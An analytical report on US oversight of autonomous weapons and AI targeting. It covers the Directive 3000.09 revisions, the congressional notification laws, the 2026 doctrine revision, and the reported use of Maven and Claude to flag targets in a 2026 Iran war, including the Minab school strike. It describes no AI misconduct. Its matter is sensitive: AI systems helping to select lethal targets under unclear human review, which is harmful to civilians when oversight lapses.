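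A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, identify and rank potential targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. It is exempt from senior review regardless of how long the operator spends on each decision. If the hypothetical launcher detector were part of an armed drone and an operator had 1.6 minutes to approve each target, the drone would still not need that review. The general rule about appropriate human judgment would still apply, but the services themselves would have to make sure that the design met it.

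The directive excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, software that only recommends targets, and some other technology. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told the trade publication DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

Finally, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

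### How the 2023 version differs from that of 2012

The Pentagon tightened some of its rules on autonomous weapons in 2023 and loosened others. Readers can check the changes against its 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which is still available with administrative corrections from 2017.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to an approved weapon | No test for when it needs a second review | New review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved |
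| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exemption for supervised defensive weapons | The weapon and the people it defends are in the same place | Networked weapons elsewhere also qualify, as do weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Who asks for a waiver | Two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries or the vice chairman |
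| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly protected | No express protection |

The rule on changed weapons matters most for systems that use machine learning. If engineers retrain the software in an approved weapon, officials now have a written test for deciding whether the weapon must be reviewed again. But the test depends on the word "substantially", and the department itself decides what that means.

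The 2012 waiver clause allowed all the review requirements to be waived "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". Hicks's version omits that exception. Scharre's note on the clause discusses only who may ask for a waiver. The omission may make little practical difference, because a separate paragraph still requires the military services to obtain legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph. But a department lawyer could no longer settle whether the legal review can be waived by citing the waiver clause alone.

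The new text also omits the Pentagon's 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. But a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would not qualify for the first exemption. It would need senior approval unless another exemption covered it.

Outsiders could work this out because the Pentagon announced the 2023 version on the day it took effect, briefed reporters by telephone and posted the text online. Scharre published his line-by-line comparison twelve days later. Nobody outside the government can make such a comparison for Hegseth's 2025 directive on air strikes.

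The directive's approval rules are public, but the Pentagon has been much less open about whether and how it applies them. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to the news site, either no weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official would not say whether any individual weapon had been through the process, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Nearly two years later, DefenseScoop (2024) found officials still "tight-lipped" about which weapons they had reviewed and with what result.

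### The three notification laws

Congress has passed three laws that require the defence secretary to inform the congressional defence committees, which are the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees. The first law covers the directive itself, the second covers the approved weapons and the third covers the waivers.

| Law | What triggers it | Deadline | What the committees receive |
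|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251 of the 2024 defence act | A modification of Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the modification | A briefing that describes the change and explains the reasons |
| Section 1066 of the 2025 defence act | The calendar | 31 December each year, from 2025 to 2029 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with a comprehensive list; since the 2026 act it must also cover legal reviews |
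| 10 U.S.C. 130g, added by the 2026 defence act | A waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor | 30 days after the waiver | A written notice with the reason, a description of the weapon or technology, and the expected duration |

The first law, U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), is the weakest as written. It requires a briefing but no written document, so there may be little for a later requester to obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. It also refers only to Directive 3000.09, whereas the law on waivers extends to "any successor directive". If the Pentagon cancelled the directive and issued a new one under another number, it could argue that it had not modified anything. The committees would probably disagree, since cancelling a policy is a major change to it.

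Because the report is annual, the Pentagon could approve a weapon in January and use it for most of a year before the report was due. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* lets the secretary decide which past periods the first report should cover, and each later report covers the time since the previous one. The first report was due at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, so if the committees received a list, it had not changed what the Pentagon would say in public.

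The notice rules are strictest for waivers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the notice to be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The provision shares its number, 130g, with another section of the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* chapter that does not concern autonomous weapons. Neither section 1061 nor section 251 requires anyone to publish what the committees receive.

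The third law covers waivers but not exemptions, which limits how much it can reveal. When officials decide that a weapon is semi-autonomous, or that it only defends a base, the weapon is exempt from review, so there is no review to waive. Since 2023, the Pentagon's acquisition rules have been supposed to make staff document that decision before development and again before fielding. Those documents would show how officials distinguish exempt weapons from those that need review, but the third law does not require the Pentagon to send them to Congress.

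### Four changes, two notices

Suppose first that the Pentagon amends the directive so that weapons defending a base no longer need an operator to supervise them. Section 251 would require that the committees be briefed within 30 days. The public would learn of the amendment only if the department published it, as it did in 2023, or if someone in Congress disclosed it.

Suppose next that, during a war, the deputy secretary waives the senior review for a new armed drone that hunts missile launchers. The law on waivers requires written notice within 30 days, so forces could have been using the drone for nearly a month before the committees are notified. The law does not give the committees a chance to object beforehand.

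The third change lowers the launcher detector's operating threshold. If the detector only recommends targets to officers, none of the three laws requires a notice, no matter how many more wrong recommendations the change produces.

Suppose instead that the same detector guides an approved autonomous drone, with no officer to catch its mistakes. The directive then requires retesting, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. An engineer could argue that only a setting has changed, not the algorithm. A reviewer could answer that the drone now attacks objects it would previously have ignored. Even if the reviewer won, the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress within 30 days. Congress might learn of the new approval from the next annual report.

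In the last case, a commander issues a new rule of engagement that lets air defence crews switch to automatic mode against any aircraft that does not answer an identification query. This moves the power to start an attack from a person to a program, as happened with the Patriot in 1991. None of the three laws requires a notice, because the directive stays the same, the deputy secretary waives nothing and the weapon is not new. Section 1264, the broader law on frameworks for using force, might require one.

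Only the amendment and the waiver trigger a prompt notice. In both cases a senior official in Washington signs a document, so the law can tie the notice to a specific event. Threshold changes may be far more frequent, and a notice for each one would overwhelm the committees. A law could avoid this by requiring notice only when a change raised the expected share of wrong targets by more than a set amount.

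### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's other title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the autonomous weapons directive. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year to keep pace with AI. The White House publicly announced the memorandum on the day of signing in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

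The memorandum gives little idea of what the update should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the update must fit a general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to deployment while keeping systems reliable and controllable. It does not mention the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver, so the Pentagon could claim to comply whether it added reviews or removed them.

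No reliable public source shows whether the Pentagon issued the update, published it or briefed Congress about it. If Hegseth issued it on the last permitted day, the briefing was due by 3 October. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, in which case it owed Congress no briefing, because section 251 applies only once the directive has changed. Or it may have issued the update without announcing it. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Both earlier versions of the directive were marked as cleared for public release, so a restricted version would break with past practice, but the memorandum does not require publication.

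The memorandum also set the same 90-day deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". The annex appears to be part of the memorandum, not the directive. If so, section 251 would not require a briefing on it, even if the annex set conditions for using AI in attacks.

One passage requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor who wanted to retrain the launcher detector would presumably have to tell the Pentagon first, if the change counted as material. That would partly solve the problem of the commander who never hears that an engineer has lowered a threshold. But the passage does not require anyone to tell Congress, and it does not cover changes that the military's own engineers make.

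Outside experts disagree about how far the update should go. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the existing definitions updated and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the directive should also cover software that commands a weapon and directs its force. Its definition would still require the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program that only recommends targets would not be covered. But CSIS also says the directive would then reach any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might well include Lavender. The Pentagon would have to choose between those two readings.

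The directive's wording matters because two of the three notification laws depend on its scope. If the Pentagon brought targeting software under the senior review, any waiver for such software would require a notice to Congress. If it added a fifth exemption instead, it would need fewer waivers and send fewer notices, even though Congress had not changed the law. The briefing under section 251 would be the committees' best chance to notice such a change.

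### Proposals in the 2027 defence bill

Congress could also write some of these rules into law. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released draft text for the 2027 defence bill on 26 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June.

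The House version would address the software that the directive leaves out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. These include systems for developing targets and recommending attacks, so the guidelines would cover the launcher detector. They would govern how the Pentagon uses such a system, but would not in themselves require anyone to tell Congress that its threshold had changed.

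The Senate committee approved rules that would put the directive's central phrase into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department would have to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Pentagon can drop the phrase from its own directive with a deputy secretary's signature, and section 251 only requires it to explain the change to Congress afterwards, but it could not drop a requirement in a statute. The word "appropriate" would still be flexible, though, and a court would have little basis for deciding what it requires.

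A separate Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 8 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

It is less clear whether the defence bill would create new reporting duties. War on the Rocks, in a review largely about acquisition, found plenty of reporting requirements in the Senate version, but these may not concern autonomous weapons or targeting software. Both committees formally reported their bills on 15 June. Each chamber then still had to pass its own version and negotiate a common text with the other, so neither the House guidelines nor the Senate standard was yet law.

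### The counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon can publish a policy quickly. Hegseth's memorandum on shooting down unauthorised drones is dated 28 September 2026, and the department released it four days later. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the five-page memo aims to reduce delays in approving radio frequencies, reviewing safety and clearing software to run on military networks. It requires officials to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. JIATF-401, the task force that coordinates the military's counter-drone work, is to collect technical data and hazard assessments for the safety reviews.

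As reported, Hegseth's memorandum does not transfer the power to shoot down a drone from one commander to another, but it could make cautious officials readier to approve requests to employ counter-drone equipment. They must record any delay or denial of such a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This puts the burden on the official who refuses, whereas it fell on the officer who wanted to strike when Gersten had to phone for a higher casualty limit. The rule seems to concern requests for equipment more than individual shots.

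Directive 3000.09 already exempts many of these weapons from senior review, such as an automatic gun that defends a base against a drone attack under an operator's supervision. The Pentagon therefore needs no waiver to field such a gun, and the law on waivers does not require it to notify Congress. However, the exemption covers only the interception of attacks, and it is debatable whether a drone that merely photographs the base is attacking it.

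Hegseth then issued a "corrected copy" dated 5 November. A footnote identifies the paragraphs from which he removed references to a deputy general counsel, a senior lawyer responsible for certain weapons programmes. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new copy drops a sentence saying that this lawyer would help coordinate reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

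The footnote marking the revision gives readers more notice than the 2018 targeting doctrine gave about the end of the casualty cut-off values. But as Vincent quotes it, the footnote mentions only the removal, not the new route for legal reviews. The Pentagon also seems to have been less open about the correction than about the original. Vincent viewed a copy on 10 November and relied on an anonymous source to confirm it was genuine. Spokespersons did not immediately explain the change.

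### What a new command would and would not control

The corrected memorandum appeared while senior officials were building up Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had announced at the end of September. Despite its name, the command does not necessarily decide when autonomous weapons attack, because "authority" has several meanings in these documents.

One kind of authority is the authority to buy weapons and deliver them to units. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* stated that the United States had been slow to field drones in large numbers, and created an official for this purpose. Another is "authority to operate", a cybersecurity permission to run software on the department's networks. The counter-drone memorandum is meant to shorten the wait for this permission from months to days or weeks. A programme manager can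 hold both kinds of authority without being allowed to approve strikes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee describes its 2027 bill as permitting a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", which would run military operations. The head of such a command could not approve a new autonomous weapon alone. Under Directive 3000.09, combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in line with the weapons' design, testing and approval, and they need senior officials' consent to modify an exempt weapon so that it falls outside its exemption.

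Who approved the attacks would depend on how the defence secretary used the new command. If the command trained drone units and lent them to Central Command, officers in Central Command would presumably still decide what those units attacked. If the secretary gave the command its own missions, its commander would need targeting authority for them. The secretary could grant that authority through orders and rules of engagement, without amending the directive or asking for a waiver, so neither section 251 nor the law on waivers would require him to tell Congress.

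## The April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine

The Pentagon posts its directive on autonomous weapons on a public website, but not the current edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, its manual for choosing and approving targets. On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had approved a new edition in April without telling the public. The new edition describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates the action. A new chapter on the future of targeting anticipates a move to a human on the loop, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

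### What force doctrine has

Commanders had to follow the 2018 edition, the latest that the public can read, except in exceptional circumstances. The Joint Staff weakened that rule on 1 January 2019, so commanders no longer need exceptional circumstances to depart from doctrine. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's web page *Joint Publications Operations Series*, joint doctrine has been "official advice" since that date, and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". The Joint Staff planned to put this wording in the prefaces of later publications, so it probably appears in the 2026 edition.

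Even the stricter wording did not determine who could approve a strike. In the 2018 preface, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they did not intend to restrict a commander's authority to organise the force and carry out the mission. An officer who may approve strikes that endanger up to 15 civilians gets that power from an order, and a new edition of the manual does not raise the limit or give the decision to a program.

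Doctrine affects practice more slowly, through training. At the Joint Targeting School in Virginia Beach, up to 30 students at a time spend ten days learning the targeting cycle. The school's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) requires them to score at least 80% on each of two exams on "doctrinal information". The course prepares them for targeting jobs in headquarters, where they will use the terms and procedures they learned.

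A change in doctrine can therefore come well before a change in authority. Suppose a future edition describes a system that finds missile launchers and attacks them unless a supervisor stops it. One of the services might ask industry for such a system, and engineers might build it. Senior officials would have to review it under Directive 3000.09 unless it qualified for an exemption. Finally, a commander would issue orders allowing a unit to use it in a particular area. Only those orders would give the system the authority to start attacks, and they might come years after the doctrine or not at all.

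Crews can also automate more than their manuals advise, so cautious guidance is weak evidence of cautious practice. In 1991, for example, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode despite the Army's original advice.

### Forecasts and instructions

The quotations in the Bloomberg News story mix predictions with rules that apply now.

| What the drafters write | Kind of statement | What it requires of a commander today |
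|---|---|---|
| AI may initiate actions while people monitor it | Forecast | Nothing |
| Future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" | Forecast | Nothing |
| AI will "increase the tempo of operations" | Forecast | Nothing |
| Commanders will "need to harness the power of AI" | Encouragement | Nothing specific |
| The military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" | Instruction | Have people check what AI produces, to no stated standard |
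| AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" | A need left for others to meet | Nothing until someone writes them |
| Commanders are responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law, whatever tool they use | Rule | Answer for attacks as before |

The new edition does not include the ethical guidelines. The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the autonomous weapons directive, which could include them.

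As a statement of policy, the forecast of "completely autonomous systems" is less radical than it sounds, because the directive already permits autonomous weapons, although most need senior approval. The phrase is also vague. Tan's complaint that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means applies at least as much to "completely autonomous".

"Initiates actions" is just as vague. The action could be firing a missile, searching a database or asking a drone to take a second look at a lorry. Patriot air defence batteries in automatic mode have long worked the way the forecast describes. Extending this to attacks on people and vehicles on the ground would be a much bigger change.

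Some uses of AI under human monitoring could protect civilians. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that they hoped more automation would help fix targeting errors. A program might check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and, without being asked, flag anomalies for a person to review, such as a clinic on the map where the target file lists a barracks. The revised doctrine describes a similar use, stating that AI may compare data from several sources to corroborate it.

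An appendix to the 2026 document cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", repeating word for word a sentence the Joint Chiefs of Staff used in 2018. The news story presents the line as new. The 2018 appendix defined targeting automation as "decision support technology" and covered databases, electronic target folders and programs for matching weapons to targets, but did not mention artificial intelligence. The advice is still sound, but its presence in the 2026 edition does not show that the drafters devised a new safeguard for AI.

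The 2018 appendix also warned that if a targeting system pulled in weather data automatically, its user might not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster had reviewed it, and might make a risky decision based on expired information. It therefore directed staff to consult experts on whether automated data suited the task, which is easier to follow than a general instruction to avoid over-reliance.

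Little so far suggests that the forecasts have become procedure. None of the 25 lessons in the Joint Targeting School's August 2026 syllabus has AI in its title or stated objective, while the law of war and collateral damage estimation get an hour each. The syllabus is only weak evidence, because instructors may cover AI in lessons on other subjects and some of the teaching material is secret.

### The official replies and Agent Network

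A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg News that the revisions were "significant" and named the chapter covering AI and a greater focus on reducing civilian harm as key updates. The spokesperson attributed the revisions to a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future conflict. The previous edition came out in September 2024, 19 months earlier. If the process took several years, it began before that edition was finished and before President Trump returned to office. It is unclear whether the drafters also used lessons from the Iran war, including the strike on a school in Minab.

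A Pentagon official responded that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official did not address the forecasts.

Part of that answer came almost word for word from a press release issued the same day, which MeriTalk gives as 25 June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on work by Palantir, whose technology underpins the Maven Smart System, and by a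 newer firm, Lumbra. Defense One (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power of such agents and how the Pentagon would govern them.

The press release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets; it ensures commanders remain in charge". In the reply to Bloomberg News, the subject of this sentence is the plural "Department AI technologies", but the singular "it ensures" remains. Somebody seems to have applied a claim about one product to all the department's AI.

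Read literally, the reply also makes the wider claim that no AI-enabled weapon now in use selects its own targets, which is much harder to support. Agent Network, as described, gives commanders options and leaves the attack to them. But in March, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons. The official may have intended to make the wider claim, but the borrowed sentence suggests otherwise.

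The reply and the doctrine can both be true if they concern different times. The official used the present tense, and the doctrine also describes current practice as having a human in the loop. Neither statement rules out the Pentagon adopting other systems later. The phrase "critical operational decisions" could also allow software to start less important actions now.

The official's "always" conflicts with the doctrine if it is a promise about the future, because the drafters write that the armed forces may need completely autonomous systems, which would have no person in the loop. Even as a description of the present, "always" is hard to reconcile with a Patriot in automatic mode, unless the official does not count its rule-based software as AI or considers turning on that mode the critical decision. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could abandon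 the practice the official described without breaking its own policy.

Agent Network, as announced, is closer to the doctrine's forecast than the official's reply suggests. MeriTalk described the agents as "human-supervised" and listed "predictive targeting" among the work they would support. An agent that scans intelligence unprompted is already initiating a minor action. The commander still decides whether to attack, but the software selects which findings to present.

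### Unclassified but unpublished

The Pentagon used to be more open with this manual. In 2004, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint doctrine for targeting* (2002) was public on a Defense Department website, according to a library record. The 2013 edition, *Joint Targeting*, is on Just Security's website. The 2018 edition is in the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room, with some contributors' names removed.

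| Edition | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| January 2002 | Full text, posted on a Defense Department website |
| January 2013 | A copy on an independent website |
| September 2018 | Text released in a freedom-of-information case |
| September 2024 | No known public copy |
| April 2026 | Quotations in the press; no known public copy |

The Joint Staff does not seem to have restricted access to the new edition because of its chapter on AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, shows that readers needed a common access card to open current joint publications online, even the manuals on public affairs and religious affairs. The government issues these cards to military personnel, defence civilians and some contractors. The chart also shows that publications containing controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that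 falls short of secret, were available only on the secret network and had no web links. The 2024 edition of JP 3-60 had a link, so it apparently contained no such information. The Joint Staff may have treated the 2026 edition differently.

Officials may classify information only if they can identify damage to national security that its disclosure could be expected to cause. By leaving the manual unclassified, the Pentagon in effect accepted that the manual did not meet that test. It may still have reasons to restrict access, such as a concern that an enemy could combine harmless details from several manuals. But the news story gives no official explanation, and NATO's equivalent manual is public, so the restriction could simply be habit.

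In the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that "access to unclassified publications is unrestricted", probably to tell their own readers that they could share the manual with one another rather than to promise public access. The sentence appears in instructions about distributing copies, and the next paragraph limits releases outside the military to approved publications.

Because of the restriction, outsiders cannot compare the new edition with the old one, the way Scharre compared editions of the autonomous weapons directive. They have to rely on the quotations a reporter chose. Without the whole chapter, they cannot tell whether the drafters set conditions on AI-initiated actions or how much of the chapter concerns attacks.

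Some of the joint doctrine reaches the public indirectly. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a new version of the service's targeting manual, released on 1 May. The manual incorporates updates from JP 3-60, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. The newsletter does not identify which edition of JP 3-60 the Air Force used. The Air Force led the writing of the 2018 edition, so it could have worked from a draft of the new one, or it could have been incorporating changes from the 2024 edition. The newsletter's summary of the targeting manual does not mention AI, although its summary of another manual in the same issue does.

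No law clearly required the Pentagon to tell Congress about the revision. The three laws on autonomous weapons do not cover doctrine. Section 1264, the broader law on frameworks for using force, comes closer to covering it, but the Pentagon could argue that doctrine, being official advice, is not part of such a framework, and that the revision gave nobody new authority. A duty to report new doctrine would be easy to meet, since a senior officer signs each edition and the Joint Staff issues one only every few years.

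The revision was approved in April, and the public learned of it eight to twelve weeks later, depending on the exact date of approval. The public still does not have the text. On 4 August, the Joint Chiefs of Staff page for the series that includes JP 3-60 listed only the general manual on operations and sent readers who wanted the full list to the library that requires an access card. No later release is known.

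Anyone can now request the 2026 edition by name under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's exemption for national security secrets covers only classified material, so the Pentagon would need another ground to refuse. The request could still take a long time. The 2018 edition's case number, 21-F-0520, suggests the Pentagon logged that request in the 2021 fiscal year, at least two years after the edition came out. Six years passed between the 2018 and 2024 editions, but only 19 months between the 2024 and 2026 editions. If the Joint Staff keeps that pace, it may replace the April edition before a requester receives it.

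## What the Pentagon said about AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at US Central Command prepared target lists with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting program. According to several news reports, they also used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Officials soon confirmed that AI was helping and insisted that people made the decisions. They said much less about which people decided and how closely they checked each target. Most of the detail comes from anonymous officials, many of whom were explaining how two American missiles destroyed a primary school.

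### From data to an approved target

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike and on more than two dozen other people. These sources said Maven was used after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs, to do much of that work in several minutes.

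| Step | Who or what did it | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Record what each site is | Intelligence analysts, over many years | Anonymous officials |
| Sift the data and flag possible targets | Maven, reportedly with Claude | Central Command confirmed that AI sifted data; anonymous sources named the tools |
| Prepare the list of proposed targets | Staff using Maven | Anonymous officials |
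| Check images, law and expected harm | Imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers | Doctrine and past practice, with little detail about Iran |
| Approve the strike | Commanders | Officials on the record, without ranks or limits |
| Fire | Launch crews | Doctrine and past practice |

Claude's role is the least clearly described. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN story by Lyngaas, cites several sources familiar with the operations who said that tools like Claude went through the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* cites an NBC report that Palantir's software relies partly on Claude. Neither account explains what officers asked the model to do. An officer might give it ordinary staff work, such as summarising fifty reports about a naval base, and then judge the base himself. But if he asked it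 which sites in a province matter most, its answer would largely determine which ones he looked at, and Claude would have some of the influence over target selection that Lavender had in Gaza.

Maven saved some time by automating clerical work. In a video that Palantir posted in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the program and said staff had previously worked in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Software can do this without anyone checking targets less carefully. But preparing a list also involves judging each target, and people who spend hours on a list may notice things they would miss in several minutes.

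Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said Central Command had built a system that let it "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". He added that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system and improving it daily. Lyngaas notes that having more data also required more people to review the targets. Central Command has not published how many reviewers it had in February, so outsiders cannot tell whether it added reviewers as the number of targets grew.

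### The official statements

Officials made these statements about AI in the war and about the school strike. The date of Hegseth's testimony is approximate.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Admiral Cooper, in a video | AI tools help staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react |
| March | Cameron Stanley, in Palantir's video | Maven is in use across the whole department and moves possible targets into a "workflow" for leaders to consider |
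| Probably spring | Defense Secretary Hegseth, to the Senate Armed Services Committee | "We follow the law and humans make decisions"; "AI is not making lethal decisions" |
| About a week later | A Pentagon official, to CNN | A human operator "has always been in the loop", and responsibility rests with people, not software |
| May | Admiral Cooper, to Congress | He is committed to transparency about the school strike |
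| 25 June | A Pentagon official, to Bloomberg News | A human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" |
| 14 July | President Trump, to Fox News | He doubts that anybody will ever be able to say what happened at the school |
| September | A Pentagon spokesperson | The strike remains under investigation |
| 20 November | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on CNBC | The Pentagon is not using Claude for "war activities" |

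In March, Cooper and Stanley stressed how much faster AI had made the work. After the school strike became a political problem, Hegseth and the unnamed officials stressed that people were in charge. Both claims can be true, because a program that only prepares lists can greatly speed up a campaign while people approve every strike.

The official who spoke to CNN overstated the policy, saying that the department "maintains" in Directive 3000.09 that a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop. It also does not cover software that only recommends targets, so it could not have applied to Maven's target lists.

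### What "AI is not making lethal decisions" leaves open

Hegseth's sentence would be true whether an officer spends two hours on a target file or approves a hundred files in a shift after a glance at each. His promise to follow the law doesn't distinguish between these cases either because, as Lyngaas explains, the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

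It is also unclear who approved the 2026 strikes. Officials do not appear to have said whether Cooper approved them himself or which of his subordinates could do so. In 2016, Colonel Warren at least told reporters that authority had moved from Tampa to commanders in Iraq. Officials also have not published a civilian casualty threshold for the 2026 strikes, if there was one.

The public figures also do not show how long anyone spent on a target. One officer approving 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without a break would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Ten officers working 12-hour shifts would have had about seven minutes per target, and fifty would have had 36. These averages are more relevant to the dynamic targeting that Kurilla described, in which officers must approve targets as they appear. They are a poor guide to the first day of the war, because commanders could have approved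 many of those targets days or weeks earlier. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the demand for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, but they did not say to how many minutes.

The hardest point to settle is whether approval levels had changed. Hegseth's February 2025 directive concerned strikes on terrorists, and a war against Iran would need its own rules of engagement. In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced articles of impeachment that accused Hegseth of systematically dismantling rules meant to limit civilian deaths. The accusation is too general to show that any particular power moved from one level of command to another.

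Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians live and work around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team went from ten to one. The teams' reviews of targets had become routine but were never mandatory, so commanders could drop them without changing any rule about who approves a strike or making the statement that "humans make decisions" any less true.

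### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran put the number at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Los Angeles Times gives the same total and reports that at least 123 were children.

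Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited UN and Iranian officials as reporting at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas also gives 168, but as the number of children killed, citing Iranian state media. Someone probably mistook the total for the number of children. Common Dreams put the total at 175 or more in March. The highest figure, nearly 200 children and adults, comes from *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

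Massie gave the most detailed breakdown, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. He listed at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who were trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child, for a total of 156. He acknowledged that some reports gave 170. The later and more detailed counts are mostly lower, so a total a little above 150 seems most likely.

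#### How the school became a target

The building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. A wall went up between the building and the compound from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The main American intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database targeting staff used.

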